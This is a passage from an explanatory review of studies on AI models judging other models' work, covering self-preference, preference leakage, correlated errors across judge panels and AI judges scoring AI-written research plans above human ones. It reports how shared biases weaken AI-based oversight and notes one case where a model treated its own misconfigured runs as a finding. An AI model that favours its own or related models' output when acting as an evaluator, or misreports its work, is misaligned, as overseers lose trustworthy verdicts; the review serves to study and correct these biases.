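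Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove causation. The training taught the models to pick their own summary from a pair, and the preference test showed them the same kind of pair with a different question, so a model could have just kept picking its own summary. In a separate test with author labels, swapping the labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the other summary on one of two news datasets, but had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

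When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their baseline, the preference disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own losing summaries than other models' losing summaries. The other models were newer, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, and their summaries may have been better even though they also lost to the reference. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were biased against themselves. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, which is another possible source of error.

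Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler mechanism in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). Chae and colleagues describe the paper as attributing self-preference to familiarity, with judges favouring text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, based on the probability the model gives each successive word. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity, so the model would favour it even without knowing who wrote it. It should also favour text by other authors that it finds predictable.

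Later tests don't fully support either explanation. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have made judges favour the kinds of story constraints they usually selected themselves, but the judges had no shared tendency to do so. They also point out that familiarity can't explain why changing only the label on a selection changes its score. But every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so the experiment tested familiar choices, not familiar wording. In the rubric study by Pombal and colleagues, familiarity also didn't explain all the self-preference on code.

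Changing the style of the answers tests the effect of wording more directly. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same new style. The difference from the gold judgment fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. This suggests that wording caused part of the preference, but rewriting makes a text both less familiar to the judge and harder to recognise, so the test can't separate these two effects. The remaining preference could come from content the judge agrees with, as in Mahbub and Feng's rewriting experiment.

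### Why the studies seem to disagree

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that stronger models favoured their own wrong answers more often, while Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that larger models had less self-preference. An invented example with 100 questions shows how both can be true. On each question, either the judge's answer or its rival's is right.

| | Strong judge that always picks its own answer | Weak judge that tosses a coin |
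|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 95 times | 10 times |
| It picks its own answer when wrong | 100% | 50% |
| Win rate it gives itself minus the rate it deserves | +5 points | +40 points |
| It picks another model's answer when wrong | 40% | 50% |
| Excess over another model's wrong answers | +60 points | 0 |

The strong judge looks worse on Wei-Lin Chen's harmful rate (second row), while the weak judge looks much worse on Zhi-Yuan Chen's difference from the gold judgment (third row). Roytburg's excess (last row) identifies only the strong judge as biased. For choosing a plan, the third row shows how far off the verdicts would be overall, and the last row comes closest to measuring favouritism. But the excess doesn't show whether the strong judge recognises its own answers, judges them by the same standard it used to write them, or repeats the mistakes it made in them.

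The results for Claude also seem to conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in the study by Yang and colleagues, while Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own medical answers first. These are different models judging different material. Yang's study used only answers that GPT-5 and Gemini scored as equal, whereas the medical study compared Claude's ranking with those of seven other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have preferred a style it rarely produced itself on everyday prompts. Neither result shows how Claude would judge a plan.

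### Tests for open-ended plans

None of these studies used complete plans, but most of the tests can be adapted.

| Test | Can it work for plans? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Only for parts such as totals, deadlines and hard limits | A script |
| Gold judgment | Yes | Experts, or models from families that wrote none of the plans |
| Pairs of equal quality | Yes, if there are many plans | Outside scores that are precise enough to call two plans equal |
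| Another author's equally weak plan | Yes | An outside verdict that both plans are worse than a third |
| Doing a disputed step again | Yes | A fresh session that doesn't show the plan |
| Verified corrections | Yes, for specific faults | Faults and repairs that experts agree on |
| Changed author labels | Yes | A separate session after the blind review |
| Equally predictable texts | Rarely | Word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide |

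The test with another author's weak plan carries over most directly to judging plans. Suppose experts rate plan C above plans A and B. Judge A compares its own plan and plan B with plan C, several times each and in both orders. If it picks its own plan over C in 60% of comparisons and plan B over C in 45%, its excess preference for its own plan is 15 percentage points. The experts should also rate how far A and B each fall short of C, because A may be only slightly worse than C and B much worse, which could explain the excess.

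Redoing a disputed step takes less work and doesn't require experts to rank the plans. If the judges disagree about an equation in ChatGPT's inflation plan, ChatGPT can derive it in a new session from the goal and background alone. If it gets the same equation, its approval of the plan adds little evidence, because it would probably approve that equation whether or not it was right. A person or a mathematics program then has to check the equation. If ChatGPT gets a different equation, it may have overlooked a mistake when judging that it can avoid when deriving the equation itself.

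Small reviews can detect only large effects. With eight projects and three author models, each judge has 16 pairs that include its own plan. Even if the two plans in every pair were equally good, chance would typically move the judge's win rate for its own plans by about 12 points either way. Yang and colleagues had more than 1,000 pairs of equal quality for each model. Having each author write several plans for every goal would add pairs with little extra work, but plans by the same author for the same goal tend to resemble one another, so ten of them provide less evidence than one plan for each of ten goals.

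## Choosing and combining judge models

Judge models can closely resemble one another, and if eight of them make the same mistakes, asking all eight tells you little more than asking one. Anyone choosing a panel therefore has to consider how much the judges' errors overlap, as well as how similar each judge is to the models that wrote the plans.

### Judges that are too close to an author

The model that wrote a plan is the judge closest to it, followed by other models from the same family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models favoured their own families' work, and the medical rankings suggested the same.

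A third kind of closeness is harder to spot. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, sometimes from another company. The new model picks up some of the older model's habits, and the older model may favor them as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. These "students" answered 1,305 test questions, and their three teachers compared the answers in pairs. For each student, the calculation is:

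leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The leakage score for a pair is the average for its two students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other's, the score is 20%.

The scores were high for GPT-4o and Gemini (23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students) and for Llama and Gemini (16.4% and 21.9%), but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, because the score only measures differences between two judges. If both models prefer the same style, each will favor the other's student as much as its own.

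Li and colleagues then took the Mistral students, which were trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, and varied how closely the judges were related to those two models. The last column shows each score converted into win rates for two evenly matched students.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score | Win rate from the related judge and from the other judge |
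|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| The writer is the judge's student, using the same prompts | 19.3% | 60% and 40% |
| The writer is the judge's student, using new prompts | 22.3% | 61% and 39% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |

The second and third rows are worrying because the judge wrote none of the training answers, yet its preferences passed through an intermediate model almost undiminished. The low figure in the last row may mean that distantly related models are safe, or only that the older judges had less stable preferences.

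Leakage also depended on how the student learned from the teacher. The leakage score was 23.6% when the student trained on the teacher's answers and 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of the student's answers. Putting a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt produced no leakage. Mixing in other training data reduced the effect roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

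Asking judges to guess the author would not expose this bias. The three teachers correctly judged whether an answer came from their own student only 30% to 53% of the time, while a small trained classifier told the three groups of students apart with 82% accuracy.

Rewriting gave mixed results. When another model removed the students' stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on answers that people had already compared, paraphrasing didn't help. Estimating the judge's bias on held-out examples and subtracting it was the only remedy that clearly did, cutting the excess of errors in the related model's favour from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Doing this for plans would require earlier plans with expert verdicts.

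### Relations that the names don't show

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so people choosing a panel can't rule out leakage by reading documentation. A model's name may not show which model it was built on either. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write and score image captions, including Molmo 7B-D, which is built on a Qwen model. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each author's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions, and that models in some families also favoured captions by related models. They suspect reused components and overlapping training data.

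Some models make similar mistakes for no known reason. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

It is therefore better to measure how alike two models are from their answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did this with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. Only agreement beyond that counts as similarity:

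similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agreed on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

Nine judges then marked other models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The pattern held across model families, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily remove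 it.

Much of this need not be favouritism, since judges also accept mistakes they would have made themselves. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly related ones, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A plan with an insight that none of the judges share could lose points in the same way.

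Training can also make models from the same family judge differently. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared judges trained to have different characters, meaning different dispositions and values. Judges with different characters gave different scores to the same stories. They only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family, and sharing a family with the model that wrote a story didn't help them recognise its character.

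Garg's result suggests that a judge's character may affect how it scores plans even when it is unrelated to every model that wrote them. Adjusting for the judge's overall severity would not correct this if, for example, a cautious judge marked down only the bold plans.

### Why several judges may add little

Averaging works because separate judges' errors partly cancel out. Suppose each judge's score is a plan's true quality plus an error, the errors are all about the same size, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of n judges is then as precise as the average of this many fully independent judges:

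effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 1/n of a single judge's. If the errors have correlation r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's, and the effective number of judges is one divided by that fraction. With eight judges and r = 0.3, that is 8/3.1, or about 2.6.

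| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 judges | 5 judges | 8 judges | Upper limit, however many judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

When judges' errors correlate at 0.3, going from three judges to eight adds the equivalent of about 0.7 of an independent judge. Replacing the three with others whose errors correlate at 0.1 adds nearly as much without extra calls.

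The r in the formula is the correlation between the judges' errors, not their scores. Two excellent judges will give very similar scores even if their errors are uncorrelated, because both track the quality of the plans. A judge's error on a plan is its score minus the expert score, so calculating r requires expert scores for the plans.

Kim and colleagues compared the errors of 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The errors, measured against human labels, had a correlation of about 0.65. Taken at face value, that would make a panel of any size worth at most about one and a half independent judges.

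The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in a human label is included in every model's measured error. If the human labels were as noisy as the models' ratings, two models with independent errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and a measured correlation of 0.65 would correspond to a true one of 0.3. Averaging several experts' scores for each plan makes the human labels less noisy and reduces this distortion.

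The overlap is still large on multiple-choice questions with an answer key, which avoid the problem. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher between models from the same company on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points higher on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' mistakes about 5 points more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A panel of the strongest model from each company may therefore be less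 diverse than it looks, although weaker judges make errors of their own.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, suggests that models often fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Across 27,842 questions, the typical similarity between two models was 0.50 on the measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues. After adjustment for question difficulty, the typical correlation between the models' remaining errors was about zero (−0.018). In a newer test with ten models, however, a small dependence between model families remained after the adjustment.

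That matters for explaining why models fail together, but it is less reassuring for someone running a panel. If a flaw in a plan is hard for every model to see, eight judges will miss it whether the cause is shared training or the difficulty of the flaw. Zinner also found that the groups of models that failed together had almost no relation to which companies made them, so the number of companies represented on a panel is a poor measure of how many independent judges it has.

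### Eight models reviewing conference papers

The most direct test of a large panel comes from academic peer review. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the models' reviews with the original human reviews and followed the process through the authors' reply, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision.

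A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, but all eight models together scored the papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers.

This figure and the 2.6 in the table above measure different things. The formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges of the same kind. Wei and colleagues converted it into an equivalent number of human reviewers, so their figure also depends on how accurate each model is, how noisy human reviewers are and how much the humans' errors overlap. The same eight models would equal more human reviewers in a field where humans were less reliable.

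Human reviewers of such papers agree only weakly with one another. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that, across 36,464 submissions to a later conference, one reviewer's rating correlated at 0.20 with the average of the other two. Matching two or three such reviewers is therefore a modest achievement for eight models.

Even when pooled, the reviews from all eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that this measure gives the models no credit for weaknesses that only they noticed, so it doesn't show that the humans found more overall. Still, a long combined list of objections can omit many of the faults that people see in a piece of work. If the same were true of plans, a panel could approve one without noticing the fault that an expert would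 have named first.

After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with the human ratings. In a separate test, nine models acted as the person who makes the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. Part of that gap is expected, because the people who made the real decisions had also read the human reviews.

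Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and telling the reviewers not to conform. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. The researchers still consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but advise against letting a panel score papers without a person involved. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI reviews from another conference and reports a similar "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much both on the same paper and across different papers.

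### When the models also set the questions

In *Agents-as-Peers*, the protocol that Margalit and colleagues used to test order and name effects, the 12 models also write the questions, 35 each. People supply only the categories, the prompts and the scoring guide.

On questions with known answers, the judges were good at telling which models were more accurate, despite sharing errors. Margalit and colleagues found that the judges' assessments correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on factual questions and 0.87 on 611 school mathematics problems.

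The result for individual answers was weaker. One of the researchers rated a sample of the answers to the models' own questions, and across 540 of them, the researcher's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the panel's average score. The average correlation between pairs of individual judges was 0.61 across the full set. One person's ratings are noisy, and about 90% of the answers were good, which leaves little variation to predict. Still, the judges seem to have had something in common that this rater didn't share.

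The gap between 0.90 and 0.52 matters for judging plans. Averaging hundreds of answers per model removes much of the error on each one, so a panel can rank models well even if it often misjudges single answers. Comparing author models over many goals resembles ranking models, but choosing one plan for one goal resembles judging a single answer, where the evidence for the panel is much weaker.

Different models often wrote the same standard puzzles, so the 420 questions contained only 346 distinct tasks. On average, models scored just 0.04 points out of 10 higher on questions they had written themselves, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. If a model drafts the brief or the rubric for a plan review, it should preferably not be one of the competitors.

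The sample also contained 11 answers that accepted a false premise about a conference. The same models wrote and judged the answers, and they had no web access while judging. A panel like this is unlikely to catch a false belief that most of its members share.

### Putting a panel together

The safest judges come from model families that wrote none of the plans. For plans by ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, the judges could be a Gemini, a Grok and a Kimi model, after a check for known links in how developers built and trained the models. One judge per family is usually enough, since a second model from the same family is likely to repeat many of the first one's errors. Running a single judge several times only averages out its random variation.

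If the author models are the only judges available, each plan's score should come from the other families, with an adjustment for severity.

A short test can show which judges complement one another. Suppose experts plant ten faults in a set of old plans. Judges A and B find the same seven, and judge C finds only six, including the three that A and B missed. A and C together find all ten, so C is a better partner for A than B is, even though C finds fewer faults than B. The test should also include sound plans, because a judge that objects to everything would find all ten faults too.

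Koyama and colleagues built their panel for image captions on the same principle. They added judges according to what each contributed and weighted them with a simple regression, and the combined score showed less bias towards particular models. With only a handful of plans, fitted weights would mostly reflect chance, so equal weights are safer. Taking the median score can also limit the effect of one biased judge, but neither a median nor a mean helps when most of the panel shares the bias.

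Each judge should give its scores and reasons in a separate session before it sees anyone else's. If two judges give ChatGPT's inflation plan an 8 and a third gives it a 4 because it found an error in the equations, all three might settle on 7 after a discussion. The panel would look more certain, but its scores would no longer show the third judge's objection, which was the most useful information in them.

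The first-round scores should therefore stand as the result. A second round is more useful for checking specific objections. For example, each judge can be asked whether the equation in step 1 is wrong, without being told who raised the objection or how many others agreed. If the answers differ, a person should check the equation.

A report of the verdicts should give every judge's score for every plan, because an average hides disagreement. A plan scored 9, 9 and 3 has the same mean as one scored 7, 7 and 7, but it needs a closer look before anyone adopts or rejects it. The report should also list objections that only one judge raised, and show which judges are related to which authors and to one another. Readers can then see, for example, that a five-to-one vote came from three model families, and give it less weight than five independent opinions.

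## Judging AI-written plans against human-written ones

Judges from different companies can share a preference for AI writing, which becomes a serious problem when one of the candidate plans was written by a person. The physics study by Liu and colleagues, which included a human researcher's plan for each of its eight projects, suggests how large the effect can be. Four scientists scored the human and AI plans almost equally, but both AI judges scored the AI plans nearly a point higher than the human ones on a 5-point scale.

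### How the study compared the plans

Graduate students and postdocs wrote the human plans on topics from their normal research. One project was about how long the black holes at the centres of galaxies stay active, and another was about the debris a laser leaves when it shapes ceramic. Each researcher started from the same title, background and goal as the models and wrote a plan without AI, under the same headings and with the same limits of five steps and 300 words. The four scoring criteria were available to both researchers and models in advance.

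ChatGPT then corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans, with instructions to change the content as little as possible. This may have made them read slightly more like AI text, which would tend to reduce a preference for AI writing. The AI plans were not edited. They came from whatever free or cheap models the students could use between June and September 2025, typically ones such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

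Each reviewer received all 32 plans, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and scored it against a rubric. The table paraphrases what earned a 5 and a 2.

| Criterion | Score of 5 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | Logical steps in coherent phases | A fragmented plan that doesn't hang together |
| Methods | Well-justified, up-to-date methods that fit the question | Mismatched or poorly motivated methods |
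| Resources and tools | Precise needs for data, software, AI tools and computing | Important resources missing or misunderstood |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | A realistic timeline, with clear fallbacks | An unclear or unrealistic timeline, no mention of risks |

The four scientists, all co-authors of the paper, were faculty members or senior postdocs. Like most grant reviewers, they knew the broader field but weren't necessarily experts on each topic.

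### Where the AI judges and the scientists differed

The scientists gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 and the human plans 3.52. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The next table shows the AI plans' average minus the human plans' average on each criterion.

| Criterion | Four scientists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
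|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| Overall | −0.01 | +0.88 | +0.94 |

Liu and colleagues describe the AI judges' gap as smallest for methods, but in their numbers the feasibility gap is equally small for Claude and smaller for ChatGPT. The scientists thought the human plans had better methods. Compared with the scientists, the AI judges favored AI plans by an extra 0.65 to 1.13 points on every criterion. This looks more like a general preference for AI-written plans than a dispute about one quality, such as how much detail a plan needs, which would probably show up mainly on one or two criteria.

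The scientists and the AI judges disagreed especially sharply about ChatGPT's plans. The scientists gave them the lowest average feasibility score of the four authors (3.06), while both AI judges gave them the highest (4.38 from Claude and 4.13 from ChatGPT).

All the reviewers gave the human plans about the same overall score. If the AI judges are otherwise as strict as the scientists, this means they treated human plans fairly and added points to AI plans. But a judge that is a point more lenient with every plan and takes a point off human plans would produce the same scores.

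The gap didn't depend on asking about authorship first. In a separate run, an OpenAI model scored the plans before guessing who wrote them, and it gave AI plans an average of 4.51 and human plans 3.50. Shuffling the plans made no significant difference either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, gave averages of 4.24 and 3.72. Liu and colleagues describe all these gaps as roughly one point, but Sonnet's was 0.52.

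### Why swapping the AI judges would not reveal the gap

Adding up how much higher each AI judge scored its own company's plans than the other judge did gives their combined family preference:

(4.25 − 4.16) + (4.66 − 4.63) = 0.12

A more lenient judge raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, so its leniency doesn't affect the sum. The result is 0.06 points per company, far too small to mean much with eight projects.

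Both AI judges favour AI plans over human ones by nearly the same amount, 0.88 for one judge and 0.94 for the other. Each gap is about 15 times the difference between the judges. Comparing the two judges can't reveal a bias they share, so someone who had only their scores might take their close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Human plans and human reviewers were both needed to show that the AI judges disagreed with people.

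In a review with only AI plans, a bonus that every plan gets equally doesn't change the ranking. The bonus could still affect the ranking if some plans have more of whatever the judges like. That may be why the AI judges ranked ChatGPT's plans first and the scientists ranked them last, though with so few projects, chance could also explain some of the difference.

### The same preference in product descriptions

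In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer AI-written descriptions of products, academic papers and films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The same five models then chose between the human description and an AI one, with each pair shown in both orders.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Żatuchin rebuilt the results from the published counts. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The human and AI authors described the same products from the same facts, so the AI versions had no obvious advantage in content, though they may have been more persuasive to some readers.

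Żatuchin then checked whether the models preferred their own descriptions to those by other models. Every model had judged every author, so the calculation is simple:

own-model premium = average share of wins when the judge wrote the AI description − average share when another model wrote it

The premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three combined, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see how easily chance could produce a premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each author's "own" in all 120 possible ways. The premium was at least as large in 17 of them.

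The test would probably have detected a premium of 3.4 points or more, but a smaller one could exist. The models are all from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a business interest in whether models share the same preferences, though anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts.

Tests on product descriptions may miss a form of self-preference that matters for plans. Żatuchin applied the same calculation to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models read a retrieved passage and an AI-written one before answering a question. The own-model premium was 14.8 points, with an interval from almost zero to nearly 30. A model's own passage repeats the answer it would already give, so a preference for its own text can't be separated from agreement with the content. Plans fall between product descriptions and these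 passages, because plan writers start from the same facts but choose their own methods.

### What gave the authors away

Both AI judges in the physics study correctly identified all 32 plans as human or AI work. The scientists correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 76%. Individual scientists classified between 59% and 88% of the plans correctly.

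In their explanations, the AI judges associated AI-written plans with five uniform phases, impersonal prose, exhaustive lists of tools, timelines in round months and a boilerplate step on risk. They associated human-written plans with references to specific papers, exact ranges for measurements, and caution, such as testing a method on simulations before using real data. The scientists mentioned many of the same clues but often disagreed about what they meant.

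Several of the clues to AI authorship can also earn points under the rubric. A long list of tools can raise the score for resources, and a standard paragraph on risk can raise the score for feasibility, even if the judge calls such paragraphs boilerplate. Exact measurement ranges and references have no criterion of their own, although a good judge might credit them under methods. The rubric may therefore have contributed to the gap, though a model's explanation of its guess doesn't prove what influenced its scores.

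It is also unclear whether recognising AI work made the judges prefer it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 67% of the AI plans and had a smaller gap between its scores for AI and human plans than the other judges, which fits that explanation. But this is only one model, and a weaker model might also have a smaller gap because it notices fewer of the features that earn points.

### How much depends on the human plans

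The scientists scored the human and AI plans almost equally on average, but the gap varied widely between projects. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight, including the inflation project. The AI plans won most clearly on a project about merging black holes, for which the human plan was unusually thin and scored only 2.4. Without that project, the human average would rise from 3.52 to 3.68.

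Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of this correlation results from how the lead is calculated. It is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score automatically makes it larger. Even if the human plan's and each model's scores varied independently from project to project, the published spreads in those scores would produce a correlation of about −0.9.

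The AI judges' scores have the same slope but are higher, and the judges favoured the AI plans in all eight projects. If they had no preference and each project were a coin toss, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the AI judges' bias is concentrated in a few projects, but this doesn't quite fit their results. The AI plans' lead is concentrated in the projects with weak human plans, while the difference between how AI judges and scientists rate that lead is nearly the same across all projects. Weak human plans therefore affect how human and AI plans compare, but they don't explain why AI judges and scientists disagree.

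### Whether the AI judges were right

Perhaps the AI plans were better and the scientists missed it. The scientists often disagreed with one another, and some plans were outside their specialisms. Before scoring each plan, they also guessed who had written it, so a reviewer who disliked AI-written proposals could have marked them down.

A literal reading of the rubric partly supports the AI judges. The human plan for the inflation project, which describes an internship, has no fallback. ChatGPT's plan has one, but puts it in a five-month final step along with lattice simulations (a demanding numerical method), a journal paper and a conference talk. A judge that looks for a fallback will find one, but may be less impressed if it considers whether all this work fits into five months.

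Disagreement among the scientists can't explain the result by itself, because random errors make an average less precise but don't consistently lower the scores of AI plans. Reviewers who couldn't tell good plans from bad might hide a real difference by scoring everything near the middle, but the scientists' scores for the human plans varied about as much from project to project (a standard deviation of 0.59) as the AI judges' did (0.61 and 0.50).

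A dislike of AI work doesn't fit the scientists' scores very well either. They recognised DeepSeek's plans as AI-written 81% of the time and still gave them the highest average score of any author. The scores alone can't settle whether the scientists or the AI judges were right, because nobody measured how good the plans were. Both groups may have erred in favour of their own side, the scientists by undervaluing thoroughness and the AI judges by overvaluing the appearance of it.

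Human experts sometimes agree with AI judges that AI work is better. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers had 19 models write more than 260 proposals for research on American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders blindly compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. Both groups found the newest models' research designs more convincing than Snyder's.

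The older models did much worse, and GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost every model released before 2026 fell short of Snyder's designs. The physics plans date from 2025, although Snyder's published work is much harder to beat than a graduate student's one-page plan. Graders also found the models' research questions less valuable than Snyder's, but the human graders did not consistently agree on this.

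Peer reviews provide a similar example. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred AI-written reviews to those by well-paid experts in most comparisons. As models improve, an AI judge that favours AI work will be right more often, even if its reasons don't change.

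Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports tests of six models on other tasks, taken from real work at the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

An earlier round of the tests used 11 tasks, including planning research projects, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would set for a human employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

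The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as an important finding about the tested models. A flaw like this is easy to miss in a written plan because an exact limit looks like careful preparation.

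### Reviewing a human plan alongside AI plans

It is safest to have experts in the field compare the human plan with the best AI plan, and to use the AI judges mainly to compare the AI plans with one another. If the AI judges must score the human plan too, the organizers can first have them score older human and AI plans that experts rated as equally good, then correct for any gap. If the judges score those human plans 0.9 points lower on average, a new human plan that trails an AI plan by 0.5 points is no worse on this evidence, and might be better. The correction should come from the same kind of plan and the same judges, because Sonnet's gap was only about half as large as the other judges'.

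A small experiment can also help find the cause. If the human plan's score rises after a third model rewrites it in a typical AI style, with the content unchanged, the judges are rewarding the writing. If it doesn't, the author can add a fallback or a fuller list of tools to another copy of the plan and have the judges score it. An expert should then decide whether the addition makes the plan more likely to work.

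## Checking the verdicts against experts and results

The easiest outside check on a panel's verdict is to ask experts which plan they prefer. Asking them to name a specific flaw is a stronger check, because other people can look at the same step and confirm it. The strongest check is to carry out the plans and compare the results. Each check takes more work than the one before, so most of the evidence on how well models judge plans comes from expert opinion.

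### Choosing the proposals that experts choose

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Each proposal is close to a plan, with a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them, three for each of 45 questions that might motivate a project.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. Goel and colleagues, by comparison, gave their experts 45 minutes to compare two plans.

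Before the discussions, researchers who had scored the same two proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each pair's label is that one researcher's preference.

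Baig and colleagues estimated how often another expert would agree with the labels by using scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one. Those scores matched the labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

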